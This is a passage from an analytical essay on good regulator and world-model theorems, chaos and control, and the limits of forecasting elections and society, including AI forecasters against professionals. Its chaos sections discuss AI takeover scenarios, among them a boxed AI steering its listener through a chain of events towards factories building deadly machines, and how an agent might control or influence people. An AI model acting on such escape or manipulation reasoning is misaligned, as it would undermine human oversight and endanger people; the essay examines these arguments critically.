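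To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. Always producing whichever of the two is more common overall in that state would lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not the best possible. The best regulator can still choose at random between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but it doesn't need to. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three states, three responses and three outcomes. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of the states gets the usual outcome five times in six, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. Without the coin, it gets that outcome every time and the entropy is zero.

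This result is much weaker than the title suggests. A machine that pulls the lever connected to all twenty switches, whatever their positions, is a good regulator by this definition, but its behaviour contains no information about the wall. Low entropy also does not mean that anybody wanted the outcome. The theorem assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which leaves out most of the difficulty of modelling. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

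In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that see only part of their environment. Their results apply to systems that change in discrete steps without randomness. A regulator is good in their sense if, from some starting point, it keeps itself and its environment within a chosen set of acceptable states forever. They show that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives information.

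The beliefs may be trivial, though. A doorstop counts as a good regulator because it keeps a door open, but it has only one internal state and its "beliefs" never change. A detective's beliefs change as they question witnesses and rule out suspects. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that one should always begin by building a model. Their own theorem covers both cases, so it can't be used to work out how much an agent must know for a particular task.

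In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth identified conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives some information, stores what it will need, and later receives more information that determines its task. It must choose as well as possible while storing as little as possible. The possible tasks must also be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities it should assign to the system's states would change the best choice in at least one task. Under these conditions, the regulator has to store exactly the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to those states.

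Suppose someone inspects the wall of switches, goes into another room, and then learns the number of one switch that must be on. She can flip that switch by remote control or leave it alone. If it could be any of the twenty, she has to remember all twenty positions, which takes 20 bits. If she knows beforehand that it will be one of the first three, 3 bits are enough. How much she needs to remember about the wall depends on how many different tasks she might face.

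### General agents and accurate models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result along these lines. Their environment has a finite number of states, which the agent sees in full. An action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal may require the agent to reach several sub-goals in order, and may offer alternative sequences, any of which will do. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must reach every goal up to depth *n* with at least 1 − δ times the probability of the best possible agent. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. Someone who observes the agent's choices can then work out an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

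$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method amounts to offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a lift comes 70% of the time when someone presses the button. The agent must press it ten times, and must commit at the start to the lift coming either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The best possible agent will choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 or less and "at most *r*" when it is 7 or more. An observer who sees the agent switch at 7 can conclude that the lift comes between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred presses and a switch at 70, the range narrows to 69.4% to 70.4%. The agent couldn't choose so well unless its behaviour somehow reflected the true probability.

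If *P* is 50%, an agent that does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent on all goals up to depth 101 must contain an estimate of *P* that is within 7.5 percentage points. An agent that does only 10% as well must contain an equally accurate estimate if it maintains that performance on all goals up to depth 901. Even a mediocre agent therefore needs an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals.

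The result is much weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.1%, the agent that does 90% as well may misestimate it by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the true probability. The agent's model could omit such an event altogether. Large plans often fail because of rare events, so much of the worry about unawareness remains despite the theorem.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no model of this kind. It can know which action is best for each goal without knowing how likely that action is to succeed. They tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. But the method's estimates were fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

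The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and that see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. An agent that chooses at random still needs a model if it does more than half as well as the best possible agent, although the estimates from its behaviour are less precise. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs a model even if it can handle only goals with two alternative sequences, a far smaller set than in the original theorem.

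### Whether the results conflict

Value equivalence can allow coarse models where Richens and his colleagues rule them out, because the two results concern different agents. An agent with one fixed goal can ignore every distinction that doesn't affect that goal, as the poor forecaster in the fishery did. But almost any distinction will matter to some goals in a huge range of deep goals, so an agent that must be ready for all of them can ignore very little. This agrees with Grimm's proof that only an exact model is value equivalent for every policy and value function. The good regulator theorem doesn't conflict with either result, since it requires only a consistent response to each state.

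The theorem about general agents doesn't refute the objection, because it doesn't show that such agents can exist. It implies that if an accurate model of some part of the world is impossible to learn, no agent can be reliably competent at long and varied goals there. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion, and warn that training an agent to generalise widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. They also measure competence relative to the best possible agent. If even that agent would reach a goal only once in a million attempts, an agent that does 90% as well is still almost certain to fail.

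The assumptions also exclude much of what makes the future difficult to model. Every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent, but a real planner can do irreversible damage by starting a war or exhausting a fishery. The list of states is complete from the start, so the agent never meets a possibility that nobody had described. The probabilities must also depend only on the current state and action. The description "at least fifteen switches on" breaks that rule, because the risk of dropping below fifteen also depends on how many are on. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem within a small world and still have a poor model of the grand world.

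## Chaotic physical systems: where prediction fails and where control works

A forecast can fail even if the model behind it is perfect, because any measurement of a system's starting state contains a slight error. In a *chaotic* system, such errors grow exponentially, so detailed prediction fails after a limited time. A falling broom also amplifies small errors, but it isn't chaotic, because it soon comes to rest on the floor instead of continuing to move irregularly. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) lists examples of chaos in lasers, chemical reactions, electronic circuits and heated fluids. The *Lyapunov time* of a chaotic system is the time an uncertainty takes to grow by a fixed factor, here taken to be two.

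### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger (2023) calculated how soon chaos makes a forecast fail in a simplified game of pinball. A ball moves at constant speed on a flat, frictionless board with three round disks arranged in a triangle. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Heninger wrote the post, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

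Suppose the ball heads for a disk of radius *R* along a line that passes a distance *b* from the disk's centre. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ, and the bounce changes its direction by an amount that depends on 2θ. A small uncertainty *db* in the ball's path therefore becomes an uncertainty of 2*dθ* in its direction. The ball then travels at least a distance *L* to the next disk, and the uncertainty in its path spreads to

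$$db' \ge 2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \ge \frac{2L}{R}\,db$$

When a ball bounces among disks of radius 2 cm placed 5 cm apart, the uncertainty in its position grows at least fivefold at every bounce. In twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

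| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces. Heninger adds that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents any measurement finer than an atom's width, because a more precise position makes the ball's velocity less certain. This overstates the quantum limit for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the principle alone allows a starting error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would still limit prediction to about 22 bounces. No real machine could come near that precision.

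### Whether chaos limits intelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) generalise from cases like this by imagining a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had described a mind that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force and every position in nature. Heninger and Johnson reply that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. Extending a forecast by a fixed amount of time requires multiplying the precision of the measurements, so the forecast's length grows only logarithmically with precision. If good plans need good forecasts, there is a limit to what intelligence can achieve wherever the result depends on chaotic motion.

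They don't claim that intelligence becomes useless there. Anyone can predict that about a sixth of a thousand die rolls will be sixes, even though nobody can predict the next roll, and a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some systems, though, the statistics themselves change chaotically or depend on how the motion began, so even these forecasts fail.

The argument is strongest against plans that rely on a long chain of consequences that nobody adjusts along the way. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story that circulates by word of mouth. In it, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly machines. Such a plan is open-loop control, with one tiny push at the start and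 no later corrections. If any link in the chain is chaotic for long enough, the AI cannot choose the right push, however intelligent it is.

Critics accepted Heninger's arithmetic but denied that limits on prediction imply limits on skill. Heninger had pointed out that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They keep it away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. One critic replied that this concedes the point, and that professionals can keep a ball in play for days until they tire. Whatever the exact record, the twelve-bounce limit on prediction doesn't affect the score of a player who avoids the disks. That player also doesn't need to model the bounces accurately, because a value-equivalent model can omit whatever doesn't affect the agent's choices.

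Another critic objected that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, the same reasoning would rule out human plans. Yet people build cities and land on the Moon by using the regularities they have found. Chaos would limit a superintelligence to the human level only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities, which is hard to believe while science and engineering are still advancing.

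This is a good answer to the claim that chaos limits planning in general, but it doesn't establish that any particular goal is reachable. A critic who says that an AI could avoid the chaos has to show that it could do so for the goal in question. Heninger and Johnson concede that people can engineer some chaotic systems to remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and can control others, so only some chaotic systems are truly unpredictable.

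### Correcting the ball as it goes

The critics also objected that Heninger's player launches the ball and then does nothing. A player could instead nudge the ball between bounces, perhaps with magnets under the board. The data-rate theorem implies that cancelling a fivefold growth in error takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce. A ball moving at one metre per second hits about twenty disks a second, so the player needs roughly 46 bits per second, and even a cheap camera can supply many times that.

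This is an idealised minimum, for a player with a perfect model and instant reactions. The timing of the nudges matters a great deal too. Suppose the camera locates the ball's path to within 0.1 mm:

| Bounces between nudges | Error by the time of the next nudge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 mm |
| 2 | 2.5 mm |
| 3 | 12.5 mm |
| 4 | 62.5 mm, enough to miss the disk |

To cancel an error of 0.5 mm over the 5 cm to the next disk, the player has to give the ball a sideways speed of 1% of its forward speed. After three bounces the nudge has to be 25 times as strong, and after four the ball may already be out of play. A camera a hundred times more precise would let the player wait nearly three bounces longer before correcting. Fast control can therefore make up for imprecise measurements and weak pushes.

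One critic went further and argued that a system that is extremely sensitive at some points must be extremely insensitive at others, so a controller needs to act only near the sensitive points. Some chaotic systems behave like this, but Heninger's game doesn't, because every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

The two sides disagree less about control than their tone suggests. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), which Heninger and Johnson also wrote, gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must be able to supply the same kind of signal as the uncertainty that the chaos amplifies, and do so faster than the Lyapunov time. A magnet under a pinball board can meet both conditions. Their main example of a system that may not meet them is the human brain.

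### Chaos in brains

Researchers have found both chaotic and regular behaviour in nervous systems, often in the same cells. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina of a salamander or a human responds to each flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second the response repeats only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that receives smells is chaotic until the animal meets a smell it has learned, and then becomes regular.

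Prediction errors can grow very quickly. AI Impacts cites an experiment on guinea-pig neurons in which uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, and measurements of people during epileptic seizures in which it doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If a system's state is known to one part in a million, the uncertainty can double about twenty times before the forecast is useless. A forecast would therefore be useful for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the neurons and 6 to 10 seconds for the seizures.

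It is less clear how chaotic a healthy brain is as a whole, because recordings through the skull can't easily distinguish chaos from noise. RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, describes the question as still under debate. A 2025 preprint, *Chaotic Dynamics and Effects of Cognitive State in Human Single Neurons*, analysed more than 1,800 neurons recorded inside people's brains during a memory task and found signs of chaos in a substantial share of them. This doesn't show that the whole brain is chaotic, because a network of individually chaotic cells can behave regularly.

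Heninger and Johnson argue that if neurons are chaotic, there may be no adequate coarse model of a brain. A coarse model would describe each neuron by a few variables. If the neuron amplifies uncertainties at smaller scales, and especially if its statistics also shift unpredictably, those variables won't determine what it does next. The simulation would then have to include the neuron's proteins, and also the atoms if the proteins amplify their motion. At that level quantum uncertainty would prevent anyone from predicting what a particular brain will do.

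The argument requires an unbroken chain of amplification from atoms to behaviour. Computers are designed to break this chain. The electrons in a chip move unpredictably, but the circuits force each bit to be 0 or 1, so the same program gives the same result every time. Heninger and Johnson think that brains have no level that is always regular in this way, but they admit that they cannot show the chain is complete.

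A system with chaotic parts can still be predictable as a whole, as a model described by RIKEN illustrates. Toyoizumi and a colleague built an artificial neural network driven by chaotic dynamics and gave it information about an object's location. Which neuron fired at a given moment varied irregularly, but over time the neurons' firing frequencies matched the probabilities of the possible locations. A coarse description of the network based on those frequencies would work well even though its details were unpredictable. The network is artificial, so it proves only that this combination is possible.

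Even if the chain is complete, an agent that wants to influence somebody rarely needs to forecast every thought. A driver will almost certainly stop at a red light, whatever the individual neurons are doing. The evidence on chaos is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an agent could simulate a particular person's mind hours ahead, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could predict the choices people make reliably.

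### Steering with small pushes

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that the sensitivity that ruins forecasts of a chaotic system can also allow small adjustments to control it. Such a system typically passes close to infinitely many repeating paths, called periodic orbits. All of them are unstable, so the system soon leaves each one and moves towards another. The controller picks an orbit with useful properties, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes one small adjustment per cycle to keep it there.

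In the simplest case, the system's distance *e* from the orbit multiplies by λ each cycle. The controller can change some setting, such as a voltage, by an amount *p*, which moves the orbit itself by *gp*. The system's next position is then *gp* + λ(*e* − *gp*), measured from the original orbit, and this is zero if

$$p = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - 1}\cdot\frac{e}{g}$$

If errors double each cycle, the controller shifts the orbit by twice the error, past the system's current position. The instability then pushes the system away from the shifted orbit and back to where the original orbit was. Someone balancing a broom does much the same when they move their hand further than the top has leaned.

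The controller can estimate λ and *g* from recordings, so the method doesn't require equations for the system. The error must be small to begin with, because a push of limited size can't correct a large one. Ott and his colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a standard pair of equations that produces chaos. They derived a formula for the average wait before control takes hold, and the simulated waits agreed with it well. For the settings they used, the formula implies that a controller limited to pushes one-tenth as strong waits about fifteen times as long.

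Random noise occasionally knocks the system out of the controller's reach. In another simulation, the controller could change a setting of 1.29 by up to 0.2. The system stayed near its orbit most of the time, but sometimes it broke away and wandered until it came close again. It broke away less often when the noise was weaker.

Within months, experimenters ran the first laboratory test on a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin strip of metal whose stiffness changes with the magnetic field around it. They had no equations for the ribbon, but with small adjustments to one setting they held it on an orbit that repeated every cycle or one that repeated every two, and switched between them at will. By 2000, according to Boccaletti and colleagues, researchers had also controlled chaos in lasers, chemical reactions, a loop of heated fluid, a rabbit's heart and a slice of brain tissue.

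If the target is small, the system can take too long to come near it on its own. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) therefore shortened the wait by choosing small pushes that the system's sensitivity would amplify into large changes in the right direction. Their procedure worked even with noise, for systems that a one-variable equation describes approximately. Boccaletti and his colleagues note that such targeting can cut the wait by orders of magnitude, and that pushes this small would achieve little in a system without chaos, where control generally requires pushes about as large as the system's own motion.

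Thomas Lilienkamp and Ulrich Parlitz used a similar idea to end chaotic motion that would eventually have died out on its own. The American Institute of Physics reports that fewer than ten pushes were enough from each of 100 starting states, and sometimes only three. The algorithm tries many pushes, picks the one that brings the system closest to the desired state after a fixed time, and repeats the process. This is easy in a simulation, which can be reset to the same state for each trial. Doctors can't reset a patient's heart to compare many shocks, so they would need a very accurate model of it.

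If a system moves too fast for the controller to measure it and respond within a cycle, the controller can calculate each adjustment one or more cycles ahead. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) demonstrates this numerically on the Hénon map. Errors near the controlled orbit nearly double each cycle, so each cycle of delay requires measurements nearly twice as precise.

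These methods can only hold a system to behaviour already within its natural range of motion. The ribbon's controllers could choose among its existing orbits, but small pushes would not have made it do something completely different. Most of the early successes also involved systems that a few variables can describe. In 2000, Boccaletti and his colleagues considered it an open question how to control patterns spread out in space, such as turbulence or the disordered waves in a fibrillating heart.

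### Strong or fast control

A controller can sometimes hold an unstable system without observing it at all. If the pivot of a rigid pendulum vibrates up and down fast enough, the pendulum can stand upside down. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained this in 1951. For a vibration of amplitude *a* and angular frequency ω, and a pendulum of length *l*, the condition is approximately

$$a\omega > \sqrt{2gl}$$

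where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm either way needs about 32 vibrations a second. The method needs no measurements, but the pivot has to accelerate at up to forty times the force of gravity, so it is far from a gentle nudge.

An upside-down pendulum is unstable but not chaotic. In a 1991 experiment, researchers applied a similar method to a chaotic magnetoelastic beam by varying one of its settings at a steady frequency. As that frequency approached a particular value, the beam moved regularly for longer stretches, and at exactly that value its motion became completely regular. The researchers had to find the right frequency, but they didn't have to track the beam's position.

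Fusion reactors called tokamaks depend on very fast feedback. They use magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, and the plasma can hit the walls within milliseconds if the fields are wrong. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator had controlled a real tokamak in Switzerland. The network adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes.

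The network controlled the plasma's position, current and outline, which sensors around the vessel could measure and the coils could affect. It didn't predict or direct the turbulence inside. The target therefore allowed only a narrow range of plasma shapes but an enormous number of particle arrangements, and the controller succeeded partly because it didn't have to produce any particular arrangement.

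### How far ahead anyone can predict or control the weather

Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but according to Heninger and Johnson, after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on historical averages for the place and season. The usual explanation is the butterfly effect, in which the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas. People generally trace it to three equations that the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. AIP points out in *Physics Today* that this story isn't quite correct.

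In Lorenz's three equations, better measurements always extend the forecast, although the returns are logarithmic, as in pinball. In 1969 Lorenz considered something worse, that the atmosphere may have a horizon that no improvement in measurement can extend. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster before spreading to the larger scales. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of an eddy's size shortens this step to about 63% of the one before. The total time for an infinitely small error to reach the largest scale is then

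$$1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots \approx 2.7$$

times the duration of the last step. Observing eddies a thousand times smaller than the largest already gives about 99% of that time, so even perfect observation of everything smaller would add only 1%.

Recent machine learning results have cast doubt on how close current forecasts are to the limit. In 2025, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a model Google DeepMind trained on past weather, to make forecasts for dates throughout 2020. They adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts matched what later happened. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained better than chance for more than thirty days.

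Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so their result isn't a thirty-day forecast. Some of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's flaws. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, the error fell by at most 21%, and the improvement peaked at four days. Models of this kind may also underestimate how quickly the smallest errors grow. The result suggests that better measurements could still improve forecasts, but the ultimate limit remains uncertain.

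A chaotic system can be controlled before that question is settled. In 2022, Miyoshi and Sun simulated control of the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a shape like a butterfly's two wings and switch unpredictably between them. The controller made several slightly different forecasts from imperfect observations. When some forecasts left the chosen wing and others stayed on it, the controller used the difference between them to choose a small push. When it forecast further ahead, it could keep the system on the chosen wing with pushes smaller than 3% of the typical observation error.

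So a controller can steer with pushes much smaller than the errors in its measurements, as long as it keeps observing and correcting. But Miyoshi and Sun's system has only three variables, and the controller had the equations and could push the variables directly. The real atmosphere has far more variables, and people can influence it in only a few ways, such as seeding clouds. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their actions daily. The three-variable result makes weather control conceivable, but it gives little idea of how much effort that would take.

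### When observations are late or pushes are indirect

The difficulty of control depends on how much an error grows between corrections, and so on the controller as well as the system. The slow flow of rock beneath the Earth's crust may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years, so the chaos would hardly matter to a plan that lasts a century.

Suppose instead that errors in a system double every month and the controller receives one report a year. Errors then grow 4,096-fold between reports. As in the earlier example with a single measurement, a more precise report helps only until the next disturbance. A more intelligent controller can extract more from each report, but it still needs later reports to detect disturbances that haven't happened yet.

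Indirect pushes cause similar trouble. A magnet acts on the pinball itself, but someone talking to a person affects billions of neurons without being able to choose the effect on each one. An action that takes effect slowly amounts to a late correction, because the error keeps growing in the meantime. Where both problems occur, as they often do in a society, success in controlling lasers and metal ribbons is weak evidence that control is possible.

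An agent in this position may be able to change the system instead. Traffic can flow chaotically, so engineers design roads to keep it smooth. A pinball player allowed to alter the machine could block the gap between the flippers and would no longer need to know where the ball was going. Such changes take knowledge and resources to make, but afterwards they act as buffering, like the thick walls of a house.

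It may also be possible to reach the goal without controlling the chaotic part of the system. A government that wants fewer hurricane deaths could try to steer the storms, which would take constant observation and perhaps enormous force. It could also stop subsidising insurance for houses on exposed coasts, so that over several decades fewer people live there. The second plan doesn't require forecasting any particular storm. No such plan exists when the target is itself a chaotic detail, such as a hurricane reaching a chosen town on a chosen day next year.

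## How far ahead society can be forecast, and how much a planner needs to know

Nobody has equations for a society, so nobody can calculate how quickly small errors in a forecast of it will grow. The best evidence is the record of how well people, and more recently AI systems, have forecast elections, wars, prices and individual lives. Two sceptical arguments about AI rely on this record. One is that intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. The other is that people already forecast political events about as well as anyone could.

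### Engineers and chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman divide tasks by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term task, because engineers can test the design before construction. Choosing a strategy to raise a company's value over ten years is a long-term task, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. They expect AI to surpass people at many short-term tasks, but to have a much smaller advantage over human chief executives than over human engineers.

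Their reason is that uncertainty grows with the horizon. At short range, a sophisticated model can beat a rule of thumb by a wide margin. Further ahead, both do worse, and eventually the sophisticated model does no better than the rule of thumb, which anyone can use. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run some of the largest studies of political forecasting, similarly advises forecasters to skip questions that a simple rule can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between.

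Barak and Edelman compare an AI that has its own long-term goals with people who use short-term AI for engineering, analysis and security, and they argue that the AI would have no overwhelming advantage. They don't claim that AI can't make long-term plans. One reader objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that people would miss. That is true, but the AI would also have to recognise in advance that the strategy was good, and whether it could do so is in dispute. Another reader pointed out that scientists have long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, but it wasn't obvious that his approach would succeed until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. So engineers and executives don't divide neatly into short-term and long-term planners.

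### What Swedish test scores can show

As evidence, Barak and Edelman use a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues of the cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. The table lists the men's average scores by the occupation they later entered:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
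| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Politicians and chief executives earn more than the professionals but score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

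This benchmark is too demanding. The army's scale stops at 9, which is two standard deviations above average, so no group could average three standard deviations above. Doctors also fall well short of the top, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that cognitive skill is unimportant in medicine.

The figures for chief executives also fit the theory badly. Barak and Edelman count decisions that affect more people as having longer horizons, so the heads of the largest companies should have the lowest scores. Instead, they have the highest scores of the three groups and almost match lawyers and judges.

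A simpler explanation is that running a company requires many different qualities, such as nerve, contacts and willingness to work long hours. Suppose suitability for the job correlates at only 0.25 with the test score, and companies appoint the most suitable 0.1% of men. Those men would on average score 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies. This calculation doesn't involve the horizon. Medical schools, by contrast, select mainly on school grades, which raises doctors' average score.

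Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it were worthwhile. This is reasonable, but a board can only choose among candidates who also have the other qualities the job needs. To measure how much cognitive skill helps in the job, someone would have to compare the results of executives with different scores at similar companies. The Swedish figures support the weaker claim that the cleverest people don't automatically end up in charge, but they provide no evidence about abilities far above the human range.

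### Errors that no forecaster can remove

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable claim. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think geopolitical forecasts have a high *irreducible error*, which is error that no skill or computation could remove given the information available, and that people are already close to that limit.

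The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, separates the two parts of the error. Let *x* be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *f* be the probability a forecaster gives it. The score is the squared error (*f* − *x*)², so lower is better. If the best possible estimate from the available information is *p*, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-x)^2] = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

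The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Suppose *p* is 70%. A forecaster who says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, one who says 60% has 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, has 0.21. The forecaster who says 60% has made three-quarters of the possible improvement on a 50% forecast.

The limit falls when a forecaster has more information. Suppose half of these events have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, and a diligent reader of local newspapers can tell which is which. That reader's lowest possible score is 0.17. An AI that reads far more than any person could therefore have a lower limit than people do, though some error would remain for both.

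*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that people often mistake a limit of human ability for one that cannot be overcome. Its example is protein shape prediction, where accuracy stayed at around 40% until Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good reason not to treat a long plateau in human performance as proof of a limit. But a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its shape, so the answer was already implicit in the data, whereas an election depends partly on things that nobody has yet said or done.

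The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much rich data and modern methods help to predict individual lives. Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred colleagues published the results in 2020. A long-running study had followed over 4,000 American families from the birth of a child and had collected nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. The organisers gave these data to 160 teams, who predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. On a scale where 0 means giving every family the same average prediction and 1 means perfect accuracy, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

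The result is strong evidence that sophisticated methods can add very little to simple ones. It is weaker evidence of an irreducible limit on prediction, because the teams could learn from only about 2,000 families, too few to find subtle patterns among thousands of variables, and their information was six years old by the time of the outcomes.

### How quickly accuracy declines

From the mid-1980s, Tetlock asked 284 experts who commented or advised on politics and economics to make forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Tetlock's later tournaments identified "superforecasters", amateurs and professionals who consistently outperformed others. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues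 reported in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

Skill therefore extended the useful range of a forecast fivefold. But both figures fall within a single year, so they don't contradict the claim that the advantage eventually disappears.

Some questions stay predictable for longer than others. A demographer can estimate how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 2050, because they have already been born. Tetlock and other colleagues later checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy lasted longer on subjects where expertise helped. Change is slow and rare in both subjects, so the result gives little evidence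 about whether anyone can predict the outcome of a particular crisis ten years away.

Subject expertise doesn't always improve forecasts, even at shorter range. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The tournament was mainly about long-term risks, forecasts of which may take decades to check.

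### AI systems against professional forecasters

AI forecasters are usually language models inside a program that guides them through research, checks their reasoning and combines several estimates. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares them with professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so the AI can't have seen the answers in its training data. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters, because the researchers tested the systems on past events and information about the outcomes may have reached them.

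In the main comparison, a team of ten professionals competes with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these results:

| Season | Bots' score per question | Could the gap easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | No |
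| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | Yes |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | No |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | No |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Yes |

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the true answer a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the gap had almost vanished, but the published statistics imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have been somewhat better.

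The professionals still did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, and they took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Combining more bots did not help either. A team of all 274 scored −12.08.

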